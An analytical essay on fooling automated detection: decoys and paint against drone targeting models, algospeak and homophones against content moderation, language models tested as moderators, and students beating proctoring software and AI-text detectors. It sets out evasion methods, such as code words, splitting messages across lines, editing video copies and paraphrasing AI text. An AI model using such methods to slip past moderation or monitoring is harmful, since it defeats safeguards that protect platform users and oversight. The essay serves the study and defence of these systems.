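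Strike videos can't show how well paint works either, because a video of a burning striped truck shows only that the paint failed once, and a truck that a drone flew past leaves no video to post. A useful measurement would compare how often drones hit painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads in the same weeks, and separate the strikes in which the model chose the target from those in which an operator did. Ukraine's military probably has most of that data. Even then, the result would apply only to current practice. In July, Humphreys's group noted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that people still fly battlefield drones remotely, and expected AI to take on more of the work as drones multiply.

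### Ukrainian decoys

Paint is meant to make a real target look unfamiliar, while a decoy gives the enemy a fake target that looks familiar. Ukraine has used decoys most visibly to protect its American-made HIMARS rocket launchers and Patriot air defense batteries.

Ukrainian units build decoy Patriots from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment, according to an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defense officers working with or alongside the mission that supports Ukraine. The officers call the decoys medium fidelity, meaning they look real from a reconnaissance drone at altitude. That is enough because Russian crews often work with cheap drones and low-resolution video, since air defenses threaten expensive surveillance drones and both sides jam radio links.

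Decoys are also harder to spot because real Ukrainian Patriot crews limit their radio and radar emissions, so a decoy that emits little does not stand out. A team stays near the decoy and moves its parts around, as a real crew would. Russian analysts may recognize the decoy when they review footage of the strike, but by then Russia has used a strike on it and the real battery has had time to fire or move.

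A decoy's cost depends on how realistic it needs to be. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organization of European armies, puts conventional decoys at €30,000 to €150,000 each. Decoys that imitate heat and radar reflections as well as appearance cost more. Robitaille also cites a rule from earlier work that a decoy should cost less than the equipment it imitates and take less effort to set up than the enemy puts into finding or destroying it.

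Judged by cost, decoys do well against large missiles. In August 2022 a senior Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* that wooden HIMARS decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks. Published estimates of a Kalibr's price range from about $1 million to more than $6 million. Against a small attack drone costing a few tens of thousands of dollars, the decoy may cost more than the weapon that destroys it. It can still be worth building if it protects a Patriot battery, because a battery costs around $1 billion and Ukraine has very few of them.

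The reported successes come from people with a stake in them. The Ukrainian official was defending the safety of weapons that Ukraine wanted more of, and Alexander and Burlison want the US Army to supply its own batteries with decoys. Their best evidence comes from Russian claims. In May 2025 Russian officials said they had destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed up to five more. By October 2025 Ukraine had received only seven batteries and was still using Patriots.

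The Russian claims must therefore include errors or inventions, but decoys may not explain all of them. Officials may have counted a damaged launcher or radar as a whole system, pilots may have missed, and governments at war exaggerate. A count of strikes on decoys, checked against Ukrainian records, would be much better evidence, but neither side has published one.

### Kosovo, before machine vision

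During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, Serbian forces in Kosovo set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges. NATO aircrews usually flew above 15,000 feet to stay out of range of air defenses, and identified targets by eye or on a cockpit screen. After the war, investigators searched for the wrecks and counted them. No similar count exists for Ukraine.

| Serbian equipment | NATO's claim, June 1999 | NATO's review, September 1999 | Wrecks found, according to *Newsweek* in 2000 |
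|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armored personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | about 450 | 389 | 20 |

*Newsweek* took its figures from a US Air Force survey that the Pentagon had not released. NATO's commanders replied that Serbian forces had removed many wrecks before investigators arrived, so the true number of destroyed tanks is probably between 14 and 93.

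Decoys explain only part of the difference. In its September review, NATO attributed nine of 181 reported strikes on tanks to decoys. It counted 19 as repeat hits and had too little evidence to judge another 60, some of which may also have hit decoys. Poor placement also limited how well the Serbian dummies worked. Robitaille notes that some inflatable bridges stood where there were no roads.

### Chinese plans to deceive algorithms

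Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a plan in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, to attack the data, algorithms and computing power behind an enemy's AI at the same time. Attacks on data include changing how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on computing power include striking data centers and flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to waste the enemy's computing capacity.

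Chinese analysts' advice on algorithms comes closest to a cheap countermeasure. They urge planners to study how an enemy's models reach decisions and then maneuver in unexpected ways, so that units no longer fit the patterns the models learned. The Marines did the same on a small scale when they somersaulted past DARPA's sensor. This is harder for an army, because an unexpected route or formation may also be slower, more dangerous or confusing to its own side.

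An exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in Inner Mongolia, shows what the army hopes to achieve with decoys. In a night attack, the Blue side appeared to destroy the Red side's artillery, but the exercise controllers then revealed that Blue had lost more than half of its own firing units. Red's commander explained that his troops had set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting fixed on the decoys, and Blue's guns revealed their positions by firing.

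The explanation of why the trick worked comes from the commander who designed it, and the account does not show whether it fooled Blue's software, its sensors or its officers. The officers could have made the same mistake without AI. Robitaille repeats a Chinese claim that decoys can raise the survival of forces and equipment by up to 40%, but cites no test to support the figure.

The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has also warned that commanders may rely too much on AI, and has recommended exercises in which they practice recognizing and overruling bad advice. In August 2023 one air force drone regiment began mixing real and fake targets in its drills.

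### Models, poor video and hurried people

Decoys may be especially effective against AI because a good dummy is designed to resemble a model's training examples. Unless developers have given the model more information, it is unlikely to treat the wrong type of generator as a sign that a battery is fake, though an analyst with enough time might.

Decoys also fool people who aren't using AI. Robitaille describes a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy misled a helicopter pilot from 200 meters away. US military studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that camouflage, concealment and deception greatly reduced attacks on the correct targets, especially when decoys were part of the plan. In Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026), the US Army officer Turner Shaw recalls an exercise in which three soldiers held up a convoy for more than 12 hours with a fake roadside bomb. The convoy's standard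 procedure was to wait for bomb disposal experts.

Another of Shaw's exercises, in Alaska, followed the sequence that Dolan describes. Radio signals from an empty camp led the opposing side to send a drone. Its human operator saw heat and tracks that seemed to confirm the signals, and mistook the camp for a real position. Sometimes the opposing side then launched attack drones at it.

The Patriot decoys suggest that time to look matters at least as much as picture quality. Alexander and Burlison describe Russian bloggers who watched a published strike video and noticed wooden interceptors and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck. The bloggers had no better footage than the drone crew, but they could replay it and were not under pressure to approve a strike. In the laboratory, Ollikka and colleagues similarly found that people made far more mistakes when they saw an object for only a fraction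 of a second.

AI may make decoys less effective. Ukraine's defense ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, although it has published no error rates. A model can apply those checks to every frame, including ones where a tired operator might skip them. Robitaille also expects image recognition to get better at detecting wrong shadows and textures, and notes that many decoys have unrealistic heat signatures.

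The evidence therefore suggests that decoys work mainly because the video is poor and the people watching it are hurried, at least against the Russian crews in Ukraine. Tires and stripes would hardly deceive a person, so if they work, they work against models. A direct test would show the same clips of real vehicles, decoys and painted trucks to a model and to trained analysts, and vary the resolution and the time allowed. Armies may have run such tests in secret, but Shaw writes that the US Army has no formal process even for measuring how well its small units' deceptions work.

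## How do people word and edit posts to get past automated moderation?

Social media platforms use software to find posts that break their rules against things like violence, nudity, harassment or false medical claims. People trying to get a post past this software still need other people to understand it, whereas a soldier who paints stripes on a truck doesn't need anyone to recognize it.

### How the software screens a post

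The simplest moderation method compares each word in a post with a list of banned terms and flags any match. This is fast and takes little computing power, but it catches only the spellings on the list and cannot distinguish a threat from a news report that quotes one. Developers can reverse common substitutions before the comparison, such as changing "@" back to "a", but this helps only with the variants they thought of.

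A text classifier learns from posts that people have labeled as allowed or forbidden. It breaks a post into words and word fragments, then combines what it has learned about them into a score. It can flag an insult that no list contains if the sentence resembles earlier insults. A writer can cause distribution shift here too by changing one letter. The new spelling breaks into fragments that seldom appeared in the forbidden posts, so the score drops.

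Platforms use matching to find copies of pictures and videos that moderators have already judged. The software turns each picture into a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the picture is slightly edited. PDQ, a photo hash that Facebook released in 2019, is 256 bits long. The software reports a match when two hashes differ in at most *k* bits. A larger *k* catches copies that have been edited more heavily but also matches more unrelated pictures. Because matching only finds copies, it misses new material, however blatant.

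Language models can read a whole post and apply a written policy, so an operator can change the rules without collecting new training examples. They can often work out what an unfamiliar word means from the sentence around it. But they cost much more per message than a word list, and they can still miss meaning that depends on something they aren't given, such as an earlier message, the picture beside the text or a community's in-joke.

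### Algospeak

Algospeak is wording that people have altered so that other people still understand it but automated moderation doesn't flag it. Some writers change only a word's spelling, by replacing a letter with a symbol ("auti$m") or spelling the word by its sound ("yt" for "white"). Writers also shorten words ("blk" for "Black"), replace them with emoji or substitute a real word that resembles the original ("panini" for "pandemic"). Other forms keep nothing of the original word, such as descriptions ("the clock app" for TikTok) and code words, ordinary words that a community has given a second meaning.

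In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used algospeak. Most thought their videos broke no rules. The creators covered subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ life, race and comedy, and said TikTok had wrongly removed or restricted some of their work. One creator, who taught about sexual assault, said TikTok had taken down a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". Videos in which the creator partly censored the word stayed up.

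None of the creators could see how the software worked, so they learned by trial and error and by watching others. Most concluded that it searched for keywords in captions, hashtags and on-screen text, and they altered written words more often than spoken ones. Some suspected that it also analyzed the audio, and one whispered certain words.

These accounts show why people adopt algospeak, but they are weak evidence that it works. When a video with an altered word stays up, its creator can't tell whether the plain version would have come down. One creator who spoke openly about abortion rights was surprised that others felt the need to disguise the word. The researchers also recruited people because they used algospeak, so creators who had tried it and given up were probably missing.

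Researcher Daniel Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon recognizes a new spelling, and people then switch to other codes, images or gestures.

### Homophones on Chinese platforms

Mandarin has few distinct syllables and many characters for each, so writers can easily replace a banned word with one that sounds similar. Users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, wrote "river crab" to mean censorship. The Chinese word for river crab sounds almost the same as the word for "harmonize", which is slang for censoring.

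In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) used software to replace the likely banned keywords in 608 previously censored posts with homophones. The software chose the homophones partly at random so that Weibo could not block them by adding a few words to its list of banned words. The researchers posted the original and altered versions from new accounts and monitored them for 48 hours. The altered posts stayed up three times as long, but Weibo eventually censored both versions at the same rate.

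Weibo combined keyword software with large numbers of human censors. Replacing words with homophones probably delayed detection by the software, but the human censors could then read the posts as easily as anyone else. In a second experiment, for 99% of the altered posts, most of the native Chinese speakers who read the post understood it. They had been told that homophones had replaced some words, a hint that ordinary readers would not get.

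Blocking every homophone seems impractical. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that it would wrongly catch about 20 million posts a day, a fifth of Weibo's traffic. Checking the posts by hand instead would take about 15 extra hours of work a day for each banned keyword, or nearly 1,900 more censors working eight-hour shifts if people disguised 1,000 keywords.

Chinese authorities and platforms have also acted against the wordplay itself, much as Hong Kong banned masks. In July 2022 Weibo announced a crackdown on homophones and deliberate misspellings, according to *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction* on the linguistics blog Language Log. In October 2024 the national internet regulator and the education ministry began a campaign against obscure expressions and against distorting the sound, form or meaning of words. The official notice, reproduced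 in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, gives protecting minors as a main reason.

Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language* reported that the crackdown would target homophones used as code. *China*, by the writers' association PEN International, described the crackdown as an attack on the puns and code words that people use to get around censorship. Under a rule against coded homophones, a moderator can remove a pun without proving what it stands for.

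During a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, officials in Beijing told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

### Being understood and being missed

The more a writer disguises a message, the less likely moderation software is to flag it and the fewer people can follow it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure both effects in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each repeating common COVID-19 misinformation, and checked that OpenAI's GPT-4o classified them all as misinformation. The model also listed the six words in each sentence that most influenced its decision.

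A researcher then altered those words by hand, starting with the most influential. The researcher altered each of the 20 sentences at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence, with each of seven kinds of algospeak, producing 700 altered sentences. At this length, each level adds roughly one altered word.

Seven language models served as both moderators and readers. As moderators, they classified each sentence three times as containing misinformation or not, and the majority answer counted. As readers, their task was to restore each altered word, and an answer counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

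The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the moderators' results, *D(d)* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *d₀*))), where *d* is the level of alteration, *D* is the share of sentences that the model still flags, and *k* sets how steeply that share falls. At *d* = *d₀*, the model misses half of the sentences. A similar curve describes how many altered words the model can restore. The paper's most detailed results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

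| Kind of change | Altered words at which GPT-4o-mini missed half of the sentences | Altered words at which it could restore only half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Misspelling that forms another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Spelling by sound | 5.2 (beyond the range tested) | Not reached |
| Misspelling that forms no real word | Not reached | Not reached |

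Code words got past the filter with the fewest substitutions, and 80% of statements escaped when they contained four. But the model could restore a single unfamiliar code word only 40% of the time, so a reader who didn't know the code might lose the meaning well before the filter stopped flagging the sentence. Simple misspellings were easy to restore, but the filter still flagged more than 80% of sentences with five words altered. Misspellings that formed another real word gave evaders a slight advantage, too small to mean much with only 20 sentences.

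The most effective disguise for a post maximizes the share of readers who understand it multiplied by the chance that the filter misses it. Suppose a filter misses a coded post half the time. If 40% of readers can follow the code, the post gets its message to an average of 20% of them. If the readers already share the code and 95% can follow it, the average rises to 47.5%. Code words therefore work better for a closed group than for someone addressing the public. A group that wants new members also has to explain its code to them, and moderators may see the explanation.

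The reader's side of the experiment is weaker because language models stood in for people. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that the work still needs human readers. Members of a community would know code words that a model has to guess, while models may decode symbols that puzzle some people. The test also required readers to recover the exact original word, though a person can understand a paraphrase without doing so. All the sentences were in English and on one subject. A researcher wrote the alterations, which may differ from those people use online.

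GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and its threshold for code words is uncertain because it is 2.7 in the main text but 3.7 in the appendix. In the appendix, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, missed half of the sentences after only about 1.7 code words. They are not necessarily worse moderators, because the models were instructed to judge only the statement in front of them, without further assumptions, and a sentence full of unrelated words may not make any false claim if taken literally. Instructing the models to look for hidden meanings might change the results, and would probably cause more false alarms.

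### What people do after the filter blocks them

In that experiment the sentences were fixed in advance, but a person whose message is blocked can try again. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied this on Roblox, a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children. They recorded public chat in four popular games in 2024 and 2025, and text recognition software turned the recordings into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox replaces blocked text with hash marks, which appeared in about 4% of the messages.

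The team ran a language model over blocks of 50 messages to find what Roblox's filter had missed, then reviewed a sample of the blocks the model flagged most confidently. Reviewers confirmed that 322 of 440 conversations were unsafe, with content that included attempts to groom children, sexual messages, bullying and threats. In an earlier test on conversations that people had labeled, the model caught only 71% of the unsafe ones, so the filter probably missed more than the study found.

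The researchers then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages Roblox had already filtered, to see how the users changed their writing. Most often, users spread a message over several lines so that no single line contained enough to trigger the filter. Some reworded the message, altered its spelling, replaced letters with symbols or used short codes whose meaning was clear from the rest of the conversation. Others tried one variant after another until something got through.

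Roblox's filter made evasion easier because its hash marks immediately showed users what it had blocked, while TikTok's creators usually had to guess. The filter also often hid only part of a message, and the remaining words could reveal the rest.

The 94 users show a range of responses, but not how common each is or how often it works. The researchers chose them from accounts with at least seven blocked messages, and stopped reading when more accounts added no new techniques. Some odd spellings may be mistakes, since many of the players are children.

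Kaushik and Hasan recommend that Roblox judge conversations instead of single messages. That would catch messages split over several lines, but it takes far more computing power, so they suggest reserving it for users with many blocked messages. For altered spellings, they recommend pattern matching and regularly updated lists of slang, which are cheaper than a language model and may work better.

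### Coded labels on videos

A video can have an innocent title while its images convey the harmful message. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, studied videos on Kwai and on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. They used test accounts that imitated teenagers, and labeled 1,755 videos by hand as potentially harmful to teenagers. The videos' topics included sexualized images of minors, self-harm and dangerous stunts.

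At least 11.05% of the 1,755 videos used coded labels, which describe the content with harmless or positive phrases. At least 23.36% added "noise", such as unrelated wholesome slogans, large numbers of emoji or visual effects that covered part of the picture. Both figures are minimums because annotators could count only the disguises they recognized. The annotators had already judged all the videos harmful, so the figures don't show how often the same phrases appear on harmless videos. An operator would need to know how common the phrases are there before flagging every video that uses them.

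In the same study, software that used both words and pictures detected harmful videos much better than software that used only one. On a test set that was half harmful and half benign, a text-only model was right 78.6% of the time and a video-only model 72.3%. A model that combined the two reached 92.6%, and a small language model that the team trained on labeled videos reached 94.3%. General-purpose models given only instructions did badly. Claude Opus 4.1 caught 31% of the harmful videos and GPT-4 Turbo caught 17%. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) likewise argues that people who face word bans move their meaning into images and sound, which text-based moderation cannot check.

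After a month, 95.9% of the videos that Zhou and colleagues found on Kwai in December 2025 were still available, as were 83.3% of those on Douyin. The researchers report that disguised videos were more likely than undisguised ones to stay online for the first month, but the published rates combine the two groups.

Those rates may also include harmless videos that the team's own classifier flagged by mistake and the platforms had no reason to remove. In a test on 1,000 new videos, the classifier caught 98% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the rest. If 2% of the videos in a feed are harmful, a classifier with these error rates would flag about 6% of the feed, and about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. The team's classifier flagged a similar share, 6.11%, of the videos in ordinary feeds.

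Disguises seem to have mattered less once the authorities pressured platforms. After a national crackdown in September 2025, the share of flagged videos fell from 14.6% to 2.9% on one test account and from 12.9% to 3.1% on another. False alarms alone could explain the remaining flags.

### Edited copies of the Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Matching against known videos could not catch the broadcast because it was new, and Facebook's classifiers missed it too. The company said it had few such videos to train on, and that video game streams look similar enough to give its reviewers too many false alarms. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

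Facebook then hashed the video and searched for copies. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. Up to 300,000 copies, or a fifth of the total, therefore got past the upload check before Facebook found them. The true share may be higher, because Facebook could count only the copies it found.

Facebook identified more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. It said some people had worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat its software. Others had filmed a screen or shared an extract from a news report, which also changed the picture, though they may not have been trying to evade detection. Most of these edits preserved the content, as cropping did for the boxing match. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack to catch versions its image matching struggled with, such as screen recordings.

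Blocking 80% of attempts also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same 20% chance of getting through, a person who uploaded five different versions would succeed at least once about two times in three. Plain copies probably failed almost every time and heavily edited ones much less often, so someone who kept uploading heavily edited versions probably had better odds.

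### Police officers and copyrighted music

Platforms compare the sound in uploaded videos with a database of copyrighted recordings, so people can also play music on purpose to get someone else's video flagged. In February 2021, a police officer in Beverly Hills, California, played a song by the band Sublime on his phone while an activist filmed him for Instagram. That June, a sheriff's deputy in Oakland played a Taylor Swift song while being filmed and told the people filming that the video could not go on YouTube. In April 2022, police in Santa Ana played Disney songs loudly at night, and an officer told a city council member that this was because of copyright.

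The officers wanted the software to work correctly. The song really was in the recording, so a match would be accurate, but the officers could use copyright to get a video removed for an unrelated reason. The people filming could not easily avoid this because they did not control the sound around them.

The Oakland trick backfired. The video stayed on YouTube, and the deputy's remarks drew a large audience. YouTube's matching system lets copyright owners block a video, track it or take its advertising revenue. They usually take the revenue, so a correct match seldom removes the video. However, the known cases are those that reached the news, and a recording that a platform muted or removed would have been less likely to do so. Nobody has counted how many recordings were lost that way.

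## Can test-takers beat automated proctoring?

A student who cheats in an online exam only needs the right answers and can get them by any means the monitoring doesn't detect, whereas people who disguise a post still need readers to understand it. Universities and testing bodies widely adopted automated monitoring when the pandemic closed exam halls in 2020, and some have since returned to in-person exams.

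### What the software records and flags

Proctoring software runs on the student's own computer. Typically, the student shows an identity card to the webcam and pans the camera around the room, and the software then records video, sound and computer activity until the exam ends. Some products also lock the browser so the student can't open other pages.

Proctorio, a widely used Chrome extension, measures how often a student leaves the exam page, copies and pastes, makes noise, looks away or leaves the room, and whether a second face appears. It also compares each student with the rest of the class, for instance on how long they take. The teacher decides how much weight each measure gets, and the software combines them into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 60 or more is considered high.

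Each behavior the software measures is only indirect evidence of cheating. A student who keeps looking away may be reading hidden notes or working out a sum on paper, so a person makes the final judgment and can jump to the moments in the recording that the software flagged. Few teachers have time to watch every recording in full. Eindhoven University of Technology recommends always checking the fifth of students with the highest suspicion levels, so in practice nobody looks closely at the rest.

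### The Twente experiment

The most direct study of whether test-takers can beat automated proctoring comes from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) paid 30 volunteers from the university's computer science program to take a specially written test on a course they had already taken. The researchers asked six of them to cheat without getting caught, using technical methods of their own choosing, and let the six compare ideas. They told five others to act nervous, by fidgeting, looking around or muttering, to see whether that would cause false alarms. The other 19 took the test normally.

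Proctorio flagged none of the cheaters. Under the default settings, no student's suspicion level reached 60. Honest students had the two highest levels, 51 and 49, and the highest-scoring cheater came third with 48. These three students had all started the test at least three times, so their levels may have reflected interrupted sessions more than cheating. The nervous students didn't trigger the software either.

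Six staff members who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings, one reviewer per student. They caught one cheater, whose attempts to switch screens had locked her out of the test several times, and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

The reviewers relied on the software to decide which recordings to watch closely. They watched a recording in full only if its suspicion level was above 30, and made just a spot check if it was 20 or below. One cheater scored 13, so that student's recording called for only a spot check. Reviewers found full recordings so tedious that they switched to clicking on the moments the software had marked. They also noticed that a laptop camera shows nothing below the student's chest, and that the room scans were often blurred or left out the desk.

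The researchers then used their knowledge of who had cheated, which no teacher would have, to look for settings that would put each cheater among the top fifth of suspicion levels. They found such settings for three of the six. No combination worked for the other three because the recorded data did not distinguish them from honest students. Several cheaters' methods produced an odd screen size, which Proctorio recorded, but so did many honest students' computers. Changing the threshold cannot solve this problem, just as it could not separate the somersaulting Marine from the dog in the earlier example.

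With only six cheaters, the experiment rules out a high detection rate but not a mediocre one. If the software catches a share *p* of cheaters, the chance that it misses all six is (1 − *p*)⁶, which is still about 5% when *p* is 0.4. The software flagged none of the 24 honest students, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%, which would mean many wrongly flagged students in a large course.

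Computer science students are also better than most at this kind of evasion. But an ordinary student could probably have escaped notice with traditional methods, such as paper notes, which a small earlier trial had suggested Proctorio could hardly detect. That result was why the researchers asked for technical methods. A more important limitation is that the volunteers' marks did not count, so the cheaters may have been calmer than students with a degree to lose.

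Other products have similar weaknesses. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Burgess, Ginsberg, Felten and Cohney reverse-engineered four proctoring programs used in US law schools and for licensing lawyers. They concluded that a test-taker could easily bypass the anti-cheating measures in all four, and found that the programs created security risks for the computers they ran on. These researchers were experts analyzing the software itself, but the Twente students also got past the monitoring with little time and no inside knowledge.

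### Deterrence without detection

Most of the Twente volunteers nevertheless thought that proctoring would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. They note that none of their six cheaters tried the most blatant methods, such as working with a friend sitting beside them, which any webcam would reveal.

A simple model separates detection from deterrence. Suppose a student cheats when *b* > *q·c* + *m*, where *b* is the benefit of cheating, *q* is the student's own estimate of the chance of getting caught, *c* is the cost of getting caught and *m* is how bad the student would feel about cheating. The software's real detection rate isn't in the formula, so a product that catches almost nobody can deter many students as long as *q* stays high. But *q* should fall as students hear from friends who got away with cheating.

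Several studies have looked for this effect in exam scores. *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) compared nine sections of an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. Four sections used video proctoring for at least one of four tests, and all the tests drew on the same bank of questions. The 147 students in the analysis averaged 74% on proctored tests and 89% on unproctored ones. After adjusting for test difficulty and length, the estimated difference was 17 points (95% confidence interval about 15 to 20). Students also used about 20% of the allotted time on proctored tests, compared with 41% on unproctored ones.

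The time difference suggests that many unproctored students were looking things up. Anxiety about the camera could also lower scores, and might make students rush, but it would have to be severe to account for a 17-point difference. The instructors chose which tests to proctor, so this was not a randomized experiment. But students didn't know in advance which tests would be proctored, so they are unlikely to have studied harder for some than for others. For one of the two products, two trained people reviewed every recording, so those students faced more scrutiny than automatic scoring alone would provide.

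Other results vary. Alessio and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found no difference between monitored and unmonitored students. The Twente paper describes a later experiment by Vazquez and colleagues with 974 economics students. In the classroom course, students without a proctor scored 11% to 15% higher than those with one in the room. In the online course, where the proctoring was also online, the gap was 5% on one exam and under 1% on the other. Either the online students were less inclined to cheat or a webcam deterred cheating less than a person in the room did.

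*Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* (2022) is more favorable to proctoring. It compared online proctored exams with face-to-face ones in a Dutch economics program and found no increase in suspicious grade patterns. Grades also remained closely related to the student characteristics that normally predict them, a relationship that widespread cheating should have weakened. The evidence is indirect, since a few careful cheaters would barely affect a program's grades. The study also had no unproctored group, so it can't show how much the software reduced cheating.

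Some deterrents don't need any monitoring. *The effects of privacy-non-invasive interventions on cheating prevention and user experience* (Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 997 people took a simulated online test without a proctor. Some saw a reminder of an honor code during the test, others saw a warning about punishment or a message that the test was monitoring them, and a control group saw nothing. The honor code reminder lowered the odds of cheating the most. People's written answers suggest that their decisions depended on how clearly a message conveyed that cheating is wrong (*m* in the model) and how likely they thought they were to get caught (*q*).

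Earlier experiments that Mukherjee and colleagues review found the opposite, that warnings worked better than honor codes. Those studies used different designs and showed the messages at different times, so which works better remains unsettled. *b* is also much smaller in a simulated test than in a final exam. Princeton had relied on an honor code instead of proctors since 1893, and its faculty voted in May 2026 to put a proctor in every exam room.

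### A take-home exam at Brown

Chatbots increased *b* by making good answers available in seconds, even to students who know nobody willing to help. The best-known example is Roberto Serrano's welfare economics course at Brown University. After a shooting on campus in December 2025, Serrano replaced the usual supervised midterm with a take-home exam. Students were supposed to complete it without notes, but he used no proctoring software.

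Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that the 86 students averaged 96, and 40 of them scored 100. The average in earlier years had been between 65 and 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. One problem had a short, direct proof, but dozens of students gave the same roundabout argument that ChatGPT gave the graders. Serrano then announced that the final would be in person, and that only the final would count if the two sets of grades didn't roughly match. The 59 students who took the final averaged 48.6, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, and 19 of them failed.

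The shared proof is strong evidence of cheating, but the fall from 96 to 48 does not measure how much there was, because a midterm and a final cover different material. Comparing the final with earlier finals is fairer, and according to Gioino, its average was by far the lowest of any final in the course's history.

The two exams also had different groups of students, because 27 of the original 86 had left the course or didn't show up for the final. Of those 27, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. If they had cheated, the final average would probably have been even lower had they taken it. Some students had also known people who were shot.

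AI wasn't the only method. In *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026), Serrano said that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams, with points lost on the same questions. Some of the poor results on the final may also reflect weeks in which students let a chatbot do their homework and learned little. The Decoder describes a study of more than 26,000 Chinese school students in which homework scores rose 18% after students began using AI, while exam scores fell 20%.

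### Detectors of AI-written text

Many universities use software that scores how closely an essay resembles the output of language models, partly by how predictable its wording is. Rewriting an AI-written essay can lower its score because it changes the wording while keeping the content. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues used a second model to paraphrase AI-written text. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the share that a well-known detector caught fell from 70% to under 5%.

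Companies now sell "humanizers", tools that do this rewriting automatically, and detector makers have responded by training on their output. In 2025, Masrour, Emi and Spero of the detection company Pangram studied 19 humanizers. They found that many existing detectors missed the rewritten text, but a detector trained on a wide range of rewritten examples still caught it with few false alarms. This is weak evidence because Pangram was testing its own product. However, the University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas compared several detectors the same year and found that Pangram's had error rates near zero, including on humanized text, while the others did less well.

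People can also be good at identifying AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used ChatGPT for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was AI-written. Some of the AI-written articles had been paraphrased or humanized. The majority vote of the five was wrong on one article.

Rewriting therefore defeats weak detectors but no longer reliably defeats the best ones, at least for text that a 2025 model wrote from start to finish. Analyzing the wording can't show that a student took an argument from a chatbot if the student wrote every sentence, because the words are the student's own. A flag alone is also a poor basis for an accusation when most students are honest.

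### Back to the exam room

Some testing bodies have stopped trying to monitor candidates at home. The LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, went online for North American candidates in 2019, but from the August 2026 sitting nearly everyone has to take it at a test center. Krinsky, an executive at the organization that runs the test, gives test security as the main reason in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, along with fewer technical problems for candidates. The announcement doesn't mention AI, and it says in-person testing "is not a panacea".

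Remote candidates made up about 40% of test-takers but more than half of score holds, in which the organization delays a result while it investigates a possible problem. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely as an in-person candidate to have a score held. This doesn't show that remote candidates cheated more, because remote monitoring gives more reasons for suspicion, including a lost connection. The LSAT also used live proctors, so its withdrawal doesn't reflect on automated flags alone.

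The organization had already stopped online testing in mainland China after October 2025 to shut down cheating services, ABA Journal (2026) reports. It has no in-person testing there, so honest candidates also lost access to the test.

The accountancy body ACCA, which has more than 500,000 students, made a similar change in March 2026. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the change to concern about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves". Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were becoming sophisticated faster than the safeguards were, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. Most ACCA students already used test centers, which made the change easier.

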